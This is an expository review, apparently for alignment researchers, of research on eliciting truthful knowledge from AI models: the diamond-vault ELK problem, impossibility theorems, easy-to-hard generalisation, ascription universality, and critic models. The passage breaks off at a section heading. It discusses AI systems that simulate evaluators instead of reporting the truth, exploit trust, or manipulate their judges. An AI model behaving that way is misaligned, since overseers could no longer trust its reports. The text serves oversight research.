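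Training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that searches what the model has inferred about each point in space until it finds the diamond, then describes the result in the person's terms. If the diamond is gone, it reports this no matter what the video shows. Training could also produce a human simulator, a reporter that ignores most of what the model has inferred. It uses the predicted video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

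When people fully understand a case, their beliefs match what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same scores. Asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes. The two give different answers when a more capable AI runs the vault and tampers with it in a way nobody can detect. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

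Harder training questions help up to a point. Suppose a person operating the vault tries to fool an observer, and the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the correct label, a reporter that simulates the observer will be penalised, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, will answer correctly. That reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

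AI assistants might teach people more physics, so that people could ask harder questions and check the answers. The same problem would then arise with questions that were still beyond human understanding. People could avoid it by learning everything the prediction model had learned, but that might take far more computing power than training the model did.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complicated or slow reporters, in case simulating a person is more work than translating. They give a possible counterexample from the Game of Life, a simulated world made of square cells, where people might know objects only by their rough size and behaviour. A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator needs only the rough rules. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be both simpler and faster.

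These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation where it fails. They also write that it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

A direct translator would solve the problem for questions that people can ask but can't check, such as whether the diamond is still there after undetectable tampering. It would help much less when people lack the concepts to ask, because it only translates the model's knowledge into terms they already have, and only when asked. If a thief corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting an unknown property of transistors, the owners can find out that the diamond is gone, but they wouldn't know to ask about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues think plain questions like the one about the diamond may be enough for safety.

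### Why perfect feedback is not a guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net with extra variables for the agent's decisions and its reward. Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the developers can't reward the AI according to whether the sun was shining.

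The paper defines a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as one the agent considers most likely to be true. A football referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. One might therefore reward true answers in the hope that honesty follows.

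The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. It makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator never makes a mistake in the training situations.
- The evaluator does make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

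Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof compares two goals that an agent might have:

U = 1 if the answer is the one most likely to be true, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's judgement, and 0 otherwise

During training the evaluator is always right, so U and Ũ reward the same answers, and an agent that pursues Ũ gets a perfect score. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the same wrong answer, even though it could give the right one. Training could produce any agent with a perfect score, including this one.

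Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. An agent trained on the labels might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. The developers would see a difference between the two only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

This proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. If developers have no grounds for ruling out any agent with full marks, they can't rule out a dishonest one. But in real training, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, finds some solutions more easily than others. If researchers could show that it reliably favours direct translators, the theorem would no longer apply.

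The theorem also gives no probabilities, so it does not rule out a training method that produces an honest agent 99 times out of 100. It covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to read an agent's beliefs from its internal workings, so that developers might be able to reward honesty directly.

Another theorem in the paper may matter more in practice, because real evaluators make mistakes. If an agent can learn during training to predict some of the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest, whether or not the training method is indifferent. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, but the blind spots that reviewers of alignment research share are systematic, so a capable model might well learn them. Real models don't perform optimally, so the theorem identifies an incentive to be dishonest but doesn't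 predict how dishonest any particular model will be.

The framework leaves out questions that people can't pose. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share a single list of named variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. They acknowledge that an advanced AI may describe the world in quite different concepts, which could make the problem hard even to define.

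### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments can help show which habit training tends to produce, as long as the experimenters know the answers to the hard questions. Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to university-level science and general-knowledge trivia. The researchers rated difficulty in seven ways, six based on human measures such as school grade. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Because hard data costs more and contains more labelling errors, the researchers suggested that easy data can be the better choice even when only performance on hard questions matters.

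Results in mathematics were more mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to write solutions did worse when they moved from easy problems to hard ones, or from hard to easy. Reward models, however, could carry over from easy problems to hard ones, according to a summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025).

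Kordi and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with much less encouraging results. They ranked the questions in six standard benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and takes the chance of a right answer to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

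In one study, researchers divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model was trained on the easiest group and did well on nearby groups, but its scores fell quickly in the harder half.

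These studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues measured what is hard for models, which had little to do with what people find hard. In one set of mathematics problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. They consider the use of human measures a weakness of earlier studies. For supervision, though, human measures seem more relevant, because the worrying questions are those that people can't judge but the model can answer. If almost every model gets a question wrong, the model in training may not know the answer, in which case training on easy questions can't draw it out. These models had also already been through instruction training, which may have drawn out much of what they knew.

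Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Here too, training on easy problems alone seems to have limited benefit. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained at five levels of difficulty. On a test with equal numbers of problems from each level, the models trained on the two hardest levels did best. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that this kind of training mostly improves results on problems that were already easy, and helps little on hard ones even when it focuses on them.

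### A method that worked until the puzzles changed

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) give a clear example of training that looked successful and then failed. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and one of the function's outputs. The model had to find two different inputs that produce that output. After reinforcement learning on 18 such functions, it scored about 90% on six functions it had never seen.

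The researchers then made the puzzles harder. The model still scored above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs, but its score fell to 6% when they used functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs.

The model's written reasoning changed as well. On the ordinary puzzles, it worked backwards through the function, a sound method, about 85% of the time. On the three hardest variants, it did so less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings one after another, often until it reached its length limit. A reviewer who read its reasoning on the ordinary puzzles would have seen that it had learned a sound method, but would have been wrong to expect it to use that method as often on the hardest variants.

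Pang and Wang partly fixed this problem by mixing in an equal number of puzzles that each had only one solution. The model then worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder variants, and its scores improved considerably. This is surprising because the added puzzles resembled the hard ones less than the original training puzzles did. So a well-chosen set of questions can teach a method that carries over much further, even if the questions don't resemble the target. But the researchers needed a program that could score the hard puzzles to tell that the added ones helped.

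### Answers that follow something other than the truth

These experiments mostly measure skill, whereas a human simulator has the relevant knowledge and gives the wrong answer anyway. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem by testing ways to find out which statements a language model treats as true. One method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder material. Other methods use no correct answers and look for patterns in the model's activity or predictions that might correspond to truth.

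In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the researchers asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were correct. Almost every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

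The probe did better at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No other method scored above 0.75 when nearly all the available examples were safe, as they probably would be in practice. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.67.

The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their verdicts on political value judgements as to those on mathematics. This matters when a supervisor asks a badly framed question. The client who wanted seven perpendicular lines would have got a confident answer, with no hint that something was wrong with the request.

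Canavan and colleagues used only prompts and probes, so fine-tuned models might do better. They warn that when nobody has correct answers to test against, a method's failures may go unnoticed until one is catastrophic.

Somebody had written even the hard questions in all these experiments. They were hard because they came from a higher school grade, because most models got them wrong, or because they involved longer strings. None of the researchers tested whether a model trained on people's questions would raise an important question that people had missed.

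### Training agents to find things out

Joshua Clymer's "training for truth-seeking", a proposal for automating alignment research, comes closer to rewarding a model for raising questions. Clymer would score agents on how they do research, such as how they respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties. To keep agents from simply agreeing with their graders, developers would choose topics on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and combine their advice.

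The graders could start with inaccurate beliefs, as long as they could recognise when an agent was improving its own. Clymer compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide the stone but don't carry it to the target. Identifying an uncertainty often means asking a good question, so this training would also reward good questions, provided the graders recognised them.

The agents would still have to carry their habits over from work that people can grade to work that people can't. Clymer isn't very worried about skill, because he thinks agents whose skills don't carry over to complex tasks aren't yet catastrophically dangerous. He is more worried that agents will learn far more than people know and then tell people what they want to hear, which would fit the agents' training as well as honesty would.

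His argument therefore depends on the agents making an earnest effort from the start, roughly as human colleagues do, and keeping this up as their work becomes more complex, perhaps by monitoring one another. If they do, he argues, relying on them is no worse than relying on people. But an agent that makes an earnest effort to report the truth isn't a human simulator, so he has assumed away the problem in the vault example. Clymer acknowledges that developers would still need research advances to rule out serious misalignment.

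One commenter objected that matching human steadiness isn't good enough, because most groups of people who set out to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else. The commenter also expected the goals of AI agents to shift in stranger ways than people's. In reply to an earlier objection, Clymer had said that groups of people with different goals often move in good directions over time, and that he expects developers can make agents better behaved than most people. The commenter answered that an agent which acts as if it cares about the law today may not have stable goals. Good behaviour so far is some evidence about an agent's goals, but Clymer's plan depends on those goals lasting through years of work that nobody can check.

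Clymer also suggests that developers leave everything after 2020 out of the training data, then test whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and discover the main results of later research. This could measure how well agents find both questions and answers, because the graders would know which problems had turned out to matter and the agents wouldn't. It would work best for questions that people eventually asked, since graders might not recognise the value of any others.

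### Choosing a substitute for the real task

Developers who can't train a model on the work they want from it have to train it on a substitute. Bowkis and colleagues call the intended work the true task and the substitute a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned to predict those results might come to understand what drives models' behaviour, which would help it design good experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learned only to predict their flawed results.

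To find out whether the training carried over, someone would have to judge the experiments the agent designs, but people chose a proxy because they couldn't do that reliably. Current models do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly.

They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could come to understand generalisation well enough to predict when training will carry over, or they could find better ways of judging performance on the true task. Better judgement would be useful even if it took too many resources for everyday training, because developers could train on the proxy and occasionally check performance on the true task.

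Researchers can test proxies in settings where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. Success would be evidence for a proxy, but developers would still have to assume that what carries over from novices' questions to experts' questions also carries over to questions beyond the experts.

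Developers can describe a task such as designing an honesty experiment and look for a proxy that resembles it, but they have nothing to compare a proxy with if nobody has thought of the problem.

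## Can an overseer manage with only the questions it is able to ask?

An overseer may be able to avoid dangers it has not thought of. A factory manager who knows no chemistry can ask whether a new solvent will make anyone ill, and a chemist's truthful answer covers reactions the manager has never heard of. If an AI system answered plain questions as truthfully, people might not need the concepts to ask harder ones. Christiano and colleagues defend a version of this idea in the appendices to their report on the diamond vault. Christiano had earlier proposed a stricter standard, that the overseer must know everything the system knows.

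### Plain questions about whether people are safe

In the appendices, Christiano and colleagues describe what they call narrow elicitation. The model has to answer only questions that already mean something to people and whose right answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. It doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about, and they would let the model attribute such events to chance.

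An overseer mainly wants to know why things look fine. If the cameras show healthy people going about their lives, the usual explanation is that the people are healthy and the cameras work. But someone might have put a moving picture in front of the lens, hired actors to look happy, or replaced some of the people's neurons with tiny computers. In each case, somebody had to work hard to make the scene look normal. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the usual explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to identify which of the others is true.

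Another example shows where its coverage stops. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". Tiny machines in his brain may have caused him to say it, but the model can still call the number random, because Alice had no better explanation for the model to contradict. If she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", her explanation is that he learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain, the model can't truthfully confirm her explanation, even if she could never understand the machine.

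*How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would use eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in training. ARC hopes to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions the systems propose. This is just RLHF if people already know everything the model knows. Otherwise, truthful answers would fill in what people are missing about those actions' consequences.

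Asking plain questions works for tomorrow's consequences, but people often can't judge the distant future even when they have the facts. For example, no plain question covers whether an alien form of life matters morally, because deciding that might take concepts that nobody has yet.

### Leaving the hard questions to later people

The proposed solution is a form of indirect normativity, which defines a goal by what some process of reflection would conclude instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano and colleagues build this process from many short steps.

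1. The AI considers various actions, each leading to a possible future. These futures contain people whom the user might trust to make decisions, most of them versions of the user a day later.
2. The user compares these people by asking plain questions about what happened to them. If tomorrow's self has eaten in the future where the AI locks the door, and has missed a meal in the one where it doesn't, the user will probably prefer the first. Call the favourite H₁.
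3. H₁ chooses a favourite, H₂, from the same set of futures and in the same way. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
4. The process continues through H₃, H₄ and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Nobody in the chain has to judge more than a short stretch of time, and the people near the end may have grown wise enough to judge the distant future.

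The AI doesn't need to know much about what those people will think. Whatever they turn out to want, they will be unhappy if they have lost all their power, so the AI should keep them safe and acquire resources and influence for them to use later. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI acquires these things, and that people are content for it to wait while they work out what they want.

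Small errors at each step could add up and lead the chain to a bad result. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because each day's choices affect who will make the next day's choices. That seems fair, but in ordinary life a person's confused future opinions don't influence today's decisions. Here they could, because the AI acts on its prediction of the whole chain.

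If the scheme worked, it would leave the questions that nobody can pose now to people who might later be able to pose them. That could keep people safe while they catch up, but it wouldn't help them use superhuman research any sooner. A lab that has to decide this year whether to deploy its next model could ask, in plain words, whether deployment would leave people dead or powerless. If the AI can foresee the answer and reports it honestly, the lab doesn't need to understand how the disaster would happen, but if the AI can't foresee it, someone still has to do the research.

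### When the later people are poor judges

Plain questions can't detect subtle manipulation. In an example from the same appendices, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. An overseer asking about meals and injuries would have noticed nothing wrong in those five years. The model can't flag the advertisement either, because narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish a clever plan that works for incomprehensible reasons from random noise.

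Christiano and colleagues propose to get around this by comparing possible futures. Before watching, the viewer had no strong preference between this advertisement and a thousand others. In nearly all the futures where they watch a different one, they think a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad. So the AI should give little weight to the one version of the viewer who disagrees. Nobody has to work out how the advertisement manipulated the viewer, or even whether it did.

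But this means asking what would have happened otherwise, which can be hard to define. The overseer's AI can easily compare advertisements if it is choosing between them itself. If a rival AI chose the advertisement, the overseer's AI has to work out what the rival might have done instead, and it may not know which options the rival considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI that can predict the effects of a rival's scheming could also predict these alternatives. They call this plausible but far from certain, and say the problem may remain open even if narrow elicitation works.

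The comparison also filters out good influences. A friend's excellent argument might change someone's mind in only a few of the possible futures, so the AI would discount it along with the advertisement. Christiano accepts this and imagines people deciding in advance which influences they want. He admits this may be hard, since people form their views partly through social life, where others compete to persuade them.

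The AI might also manipulate its judges, since making future people pleased with their situation could be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. To remove this incentive, the researchers would have people in one possible future judge a different one. Making the inhabitants of a future easy to please would then not raise that future's score. Christiano sees a remaining weakness in that people might rate their own world far above the alternatives.

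People also need to judge a plan before the AI carries it out, because a viewer who has already seen the paperclip advertisement will approve of having seen it. But if the predicted future is full of strange technologies and customs, people today may be unable to say whether it is good. They will be tempted to judge it by how contented its inhabitants look, even though successfully manipulated people would look contented too.

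Unfamiliar conditions could corrupt people's judgement even if no one is manipulating them. Suppose people think clearly only in the air they are used to, and any other mixture drives them mad too slowly for an observer to notice. Comparing possible futures would then give the wrong answer, because people go mad in most of the possible atmospheres, so sanity would look like the odd result that the AI should discount.

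Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI favour conditions close to those in which people have lived before, rather than whatever would happen by default, because an adversary might have arranged the default. They think fairly simple reasoning and slow, cautious change could be enough, since air is not an adversary. They regard this as a general problem of rapid technological change more than a problem of alignment. With a broad rule of caution, nobody has to suspect the air in particular, but following the rule could mean falling behind competitors who are changing everything quickly.

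The construction also depends on a model that answers plain questions honestly. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that ensures this in the worst case.

### An overseer that knows what the model knows

Christiano's more demanding standard, which he published by early 2019, is ascription universality. Ascribing a belief to a system means treating the system as holding it. This is simple for a question-answering overseer, A. If you ask A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it replies "probably", you take that as its belief.

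The computation being overseen, C, may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly, so the overseer has to infer its beliefs. If C plays chess, the overseer can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. If C prints 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number weren't prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. A program that prints 1 for every number gives the same output but knows nothing about primes. Christiano counts a way of ascribing beliefs as reasonable if the ascription doesn't itself do the difficult computation. Crediting that program with knowing the primes would fail this test, because the ascription would have to work out which numbers are prime.

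Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, and Christiano doesn't try to choose between them. He requires the overseer to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C.

"Better" can't mean more accurate on every question, because even a badly informed system sometimes guesses right. Christiano defines it through the eyes of an evaluator, who might be a person deciding whether to rely on the overseer. One set of beliefs, E₁, epistemically dominates another, E₂, if the following holds:

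E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- X is any quantity with a limited range, such as 1 if a bridge will collapse and 0 if it won't.
- E₁[X] is the overseer's estimate of X. E₂ holds the estimates ascribed to the computation.
- E, without a number, is the evaluator's own expectation.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is something the evaluator might learn about the two sets of beliefs, for example that the overseer's estimate is low and the computation's is high. Roughly, it has to be simple to state, and knowing a finite number of the estimates to a limited precision must be enough to confirm it.
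- The vertical bar means "given that the evaluator has learned this".

The equation means that the evaluator's best guess about X is what they expect the overseer's estimate to be, whatever they learn about the two sets of beliefs. It has to hold for every X and every such Φ.

Suppose a factory has 100 valves, 10 of which will fail this year. A model flags 10 valves by their vibration, and 8 of those will fail. The model gives each flagged valve a 0.8 chance of failing, while an overseer that knows nothing about vibration gives every valve 0.1. For a flagged valve, an evaluator who knows the model's record and hears both figures will expect 0.8. The left side of the equation is then 0.8 and the right side is 0.1, so the overseer doesn't dominate the model.

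If the overseer learns to read the vibrations, it will give the same answer as the model, 0.8. It can also disagree with the model. If it knows that a mechanic replaced the flagged valve yesterday, it might answer 0.01, and the evaluator would side with the overseer.

No single overseer could epistemically dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's power scale with the computation it oversees. The overseer built for a computation C is called A[C]. It is preferably only slightly more powerful than C, and it may be able to inspect C or C's training. The family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

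This standard goes further than narrow elicitation because X can be as broad as whether a plan will end in disaster. A dominant overseer's estimate has to reflect everything relevant that the model knows, so nobody needs to ask about the mechanism. If a model recommends a computer design with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit, the overseer would know about the weakness and rate the design accordingly.

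### Questions with no words for them

Christiano's definition assumes a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length. He says a system may have beliefs about questions we can't express in our language. Combined with its other beliefs, these can still have consequences we can express, so we can learn something about them by asking the system about those consequences.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, overseen by people who blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers think the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say there was none. People with a wrong theory could therefore still get useful answers. They could also ask whether fewer guests would have fallen ill if everyone with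 a cough had stayed at home, and enough such answers might lead them to suspect that flu passes from person to person.

People who believe that bad air causes disease would still have to choose which questions to ask. They would tend to ask about drains and windows, and could get truthful answers for years without asking about coughs. The answers wouldn't give them the idea of a virus either. Like scientists with excellent data, they would have to invent the theory themselves.

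A broad question such as "What should we do so that fewer guests fall ill?" would avoid this by letting the AI find the relevant facts. People could test its advice at the next few parties. But advice about a new kind of AI system may concern an event that happens only once, in which case they would have to trust the advice without testing it.

Research problems are harder still, because their consequences may be remote. A mathematician in 1900 had the words to ask whether the difficulty of factoring large numbers would ever protect bank payments, but had no reason to ask. Christiano's remark shows that a missing concept doesn't put a subject completely out of reach, but the remark doesn't help an overseer decide which of the many questions they can ask would reveal something important.

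Christiano's hardest cases involve programs that work for reasons nobody understands. In one, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers, only one of which is the forecast. The other entries might track real properties of the economy that nobody has named. People can check the forecasts against what happened, but they can't check an entry whose meaning they don't know. To dominate this program, an overseer would have to guess what the rows stand for. Christiano hopes that the right guess would stand out because it explains both how the program fills in the table and why its forecasts succeed. He calls this pretty speculative.

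### Objections to the standard

Christiano acknowledges that he has no precise account of which ascriptions are reasonable, and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, describes one way ascription could go wrong. A system that is deceiving its programmers could be replaced with a table listing the output it would have given for every input. The table would act exactly as the original did, but it doesn't reason, so someone who looks for beliefs only in its internal workings would find nothing deceptive.

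Real AI systems won't be giant tables, but training can have a similar effect if it leaves harmful responses in a model without the reasoning that led to them. Hubinger thinks it may not be hard to extend the definition to include the beliefs of whatever helped create the system. Meeting the extended standard could be much harder, because people would need to understand the training process as well as the finished model.

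The definition also depends on the evaluator. An evaluator who wouldn't recognise a better belief when shown it can approve an overseer that lacks it. Suppose the evaluator in the valve example thinks vibration is meaningless. After hearing 0.1 from the ignorant overseer and 0.8 from the model, this evaluator still expects 0.1. Both sides of the equation equal 0.1, so the overseer meets the definition for this valve even though the model is better informed.

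Christiano replies that people work on AI safety because they have particular reasons to expect something bad. If they would trust the overseer over the model no matter what they learned about either one's beliefs, those reasons no longer apply, though something bad could still happen. This is a reasonable aim for dangers that people would recognise, but less reassuring about dangers they wouldn't. He would prefer a definition that doesn't mention an evaluator, but he expects that to require an account of when a belief is justified, and philosophers haven't produced one that seems adequate.

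Christiano also knew of no overseer that meets the standard. His candidates included an idealised arrangement, HCH, and debates between AI systems. *Humans consulting HCH* defines HCH as a person who can consult a machine that perfectly imitates what the person would answer. The imitated person can consult such a machine too, and so on without end. Christiano thought none of his candidates was likely to be universal without further mechanisms.

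In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu uses a puzzle once put to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to raise a doubt. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The task is to find n and the number of that house. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, since both sums are 20,706. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems, and explained only that he had known the answer would be a continued fraction as soon as he heard the question.

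Zhu accepts that people reasoning in explicit steps can check such results, as mathematicians have done for most of Ramanujan's claims, but he doubts that they could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results. An overseer that reasons this way would be good at checking answers it is given, but it might never think of the questions those intuitions would suggest.

Christiano replies that the overseer may rely on an intuition because it works, without reproducing it. If a process has been right whenever anyone checked, the simplest explanation may be that it is generally right, so the overseer can place some trust in claims it can't check. He sees a problem if the process tells the truth only to earn trust it plans to exploit. Its outputs wouldn't reveal this, so the overseer would have to understand its internal workings. The human simulator poses a similar problem, because it too has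 a perfect record on everything people can check.

The most practical objection may be one raised by a commenter under Zhu's post: working out how a convoluted program succeeds could take far more effort than running it, whereas Christiano wants an overseer only slightly more powerful than the system it oversees. Christiano answers that the overseer needs only the knowledge contained in the program, not a full understanding of how it works. For example, fitting a straight line to data is easier than choosing the line by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

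That is reassuring about straight lines, but less so about large neural networks. Christiano and colleagues themselves give a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of knowledge that might be far harder to explain than to learn. Another commenter under Zhu's post suggested that, for some purposes, an overseer could reject any computation it can't understand in the time available. This would take less effort, but the overseer might also reject valuable work based on ideas that no person has had.

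## Can models supply the questions that an overseer fails to ask?

AI systems might help overseers by raising things the overseers hadn't considered, much as a good doctor asks a patient with a fever about recent trips abroad. The patient may not think to mention a trip, but can answer the question without knowing why it matters. Researchers have tried this with models that interview users, criticise answers, report their own misconduct, or invent tests for other models.

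### Interviewing the user

People often give a model an incomplete description of what they want. Someone who tells a news service that they like tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model ask people questions about what they want, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

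They treat the user's preferences as a function f, which gives the user's own verdict on any case. The interview produces a transcript s, and a model uses the transcript to predict the user's verdicts, written f̂(s). A good interview keeps this sum low:

α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))

C is the effort the interview requires of the user, A is how far the predictions differ from the user's verdicts, and α and β set how much each one counts. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, given the conversation so far, rather than optimising this sum directly. Depending on the version, GPT-4 made up examples for the user to label, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones, such as what hobbies the user enjoyed and why.

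In the experiment, 388 people spent five minutes conveying their views. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description or labelled existing news articles. Everyone then judged a fixed set of new cases, either 16 articles, 28 situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, or 54 email addresses that might be malformed. GPT-4 predicted their verdicts and was scored on how much probability it gave to the right ones and how quickly this rose during the five minutes. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for stolen bread. For email addresses, only asking about made-up examples was clearly better than asking nothing.

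Participants said the interviews brought up considerations they hadn't anticipated. Their verdicts were similar to those of people who wrote descriptions, so the questions don't seem to have swayed them.

GATE helps users pose a task. A model using it might have asked Wentworth's client what the drawing of seven lines was for. But using the function f means assuming that users can judge any case once they see it. In the email task, the score measured agreement with the participant, not with the official standard for addresses. If a participant wrongly believed that an address can't contain a plus sign, GPT-4 scored well by predicting the mistake. Predicting a person's answers is useful to a tutor who wants to know what a student believes, but much less useful to an overseer who needs to know whether a design is safe.

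Users can't easily tell which questions are missing, although they can dismiss any that seem irrelevant. In the experiment, the researchers accounted for missing questions by writing test cases with odd characters and lengths. In ordinary use, a consideration that both the model and the user miss won't appear in the transcript. Li and colleagues also warn that interactive questioning could lead people to rely too much on the model's predictions.

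### Critics that find what reviewers miss

A critic model reads a question and an answer, then writes a comment pointing out an error. A person decides whether the comment is right. This applies the argument that people can confirm a reported bug more easily than find one.

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for flaws in summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and reviewers without help found it 27% of the time. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% for the others, so the help hadn't made reviewers noticeably more gullible. But most of the extra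 criticisms were minor.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something similar with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

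The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, but that selection also helps an overseer by showing which answers to recheck.

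These critics help an overseer judge answers, but the overseer still decides whether a flaw matters. That decision is hard when the critic reports flaws that don't exist. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs much more often than people did, though contractors working with it reported fewer than it did alone. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved. The planted bugs helped in training because the person ranking the critiques knew of at least one real bug and could see which critiques caught it. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse.

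CriticGPT therefore learned mostly from flaws that people already understood. It might also report unfamiliar kinds, but that would require the same sort of generalisation as going from easy questions to hard ones. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the resulting training data worse.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

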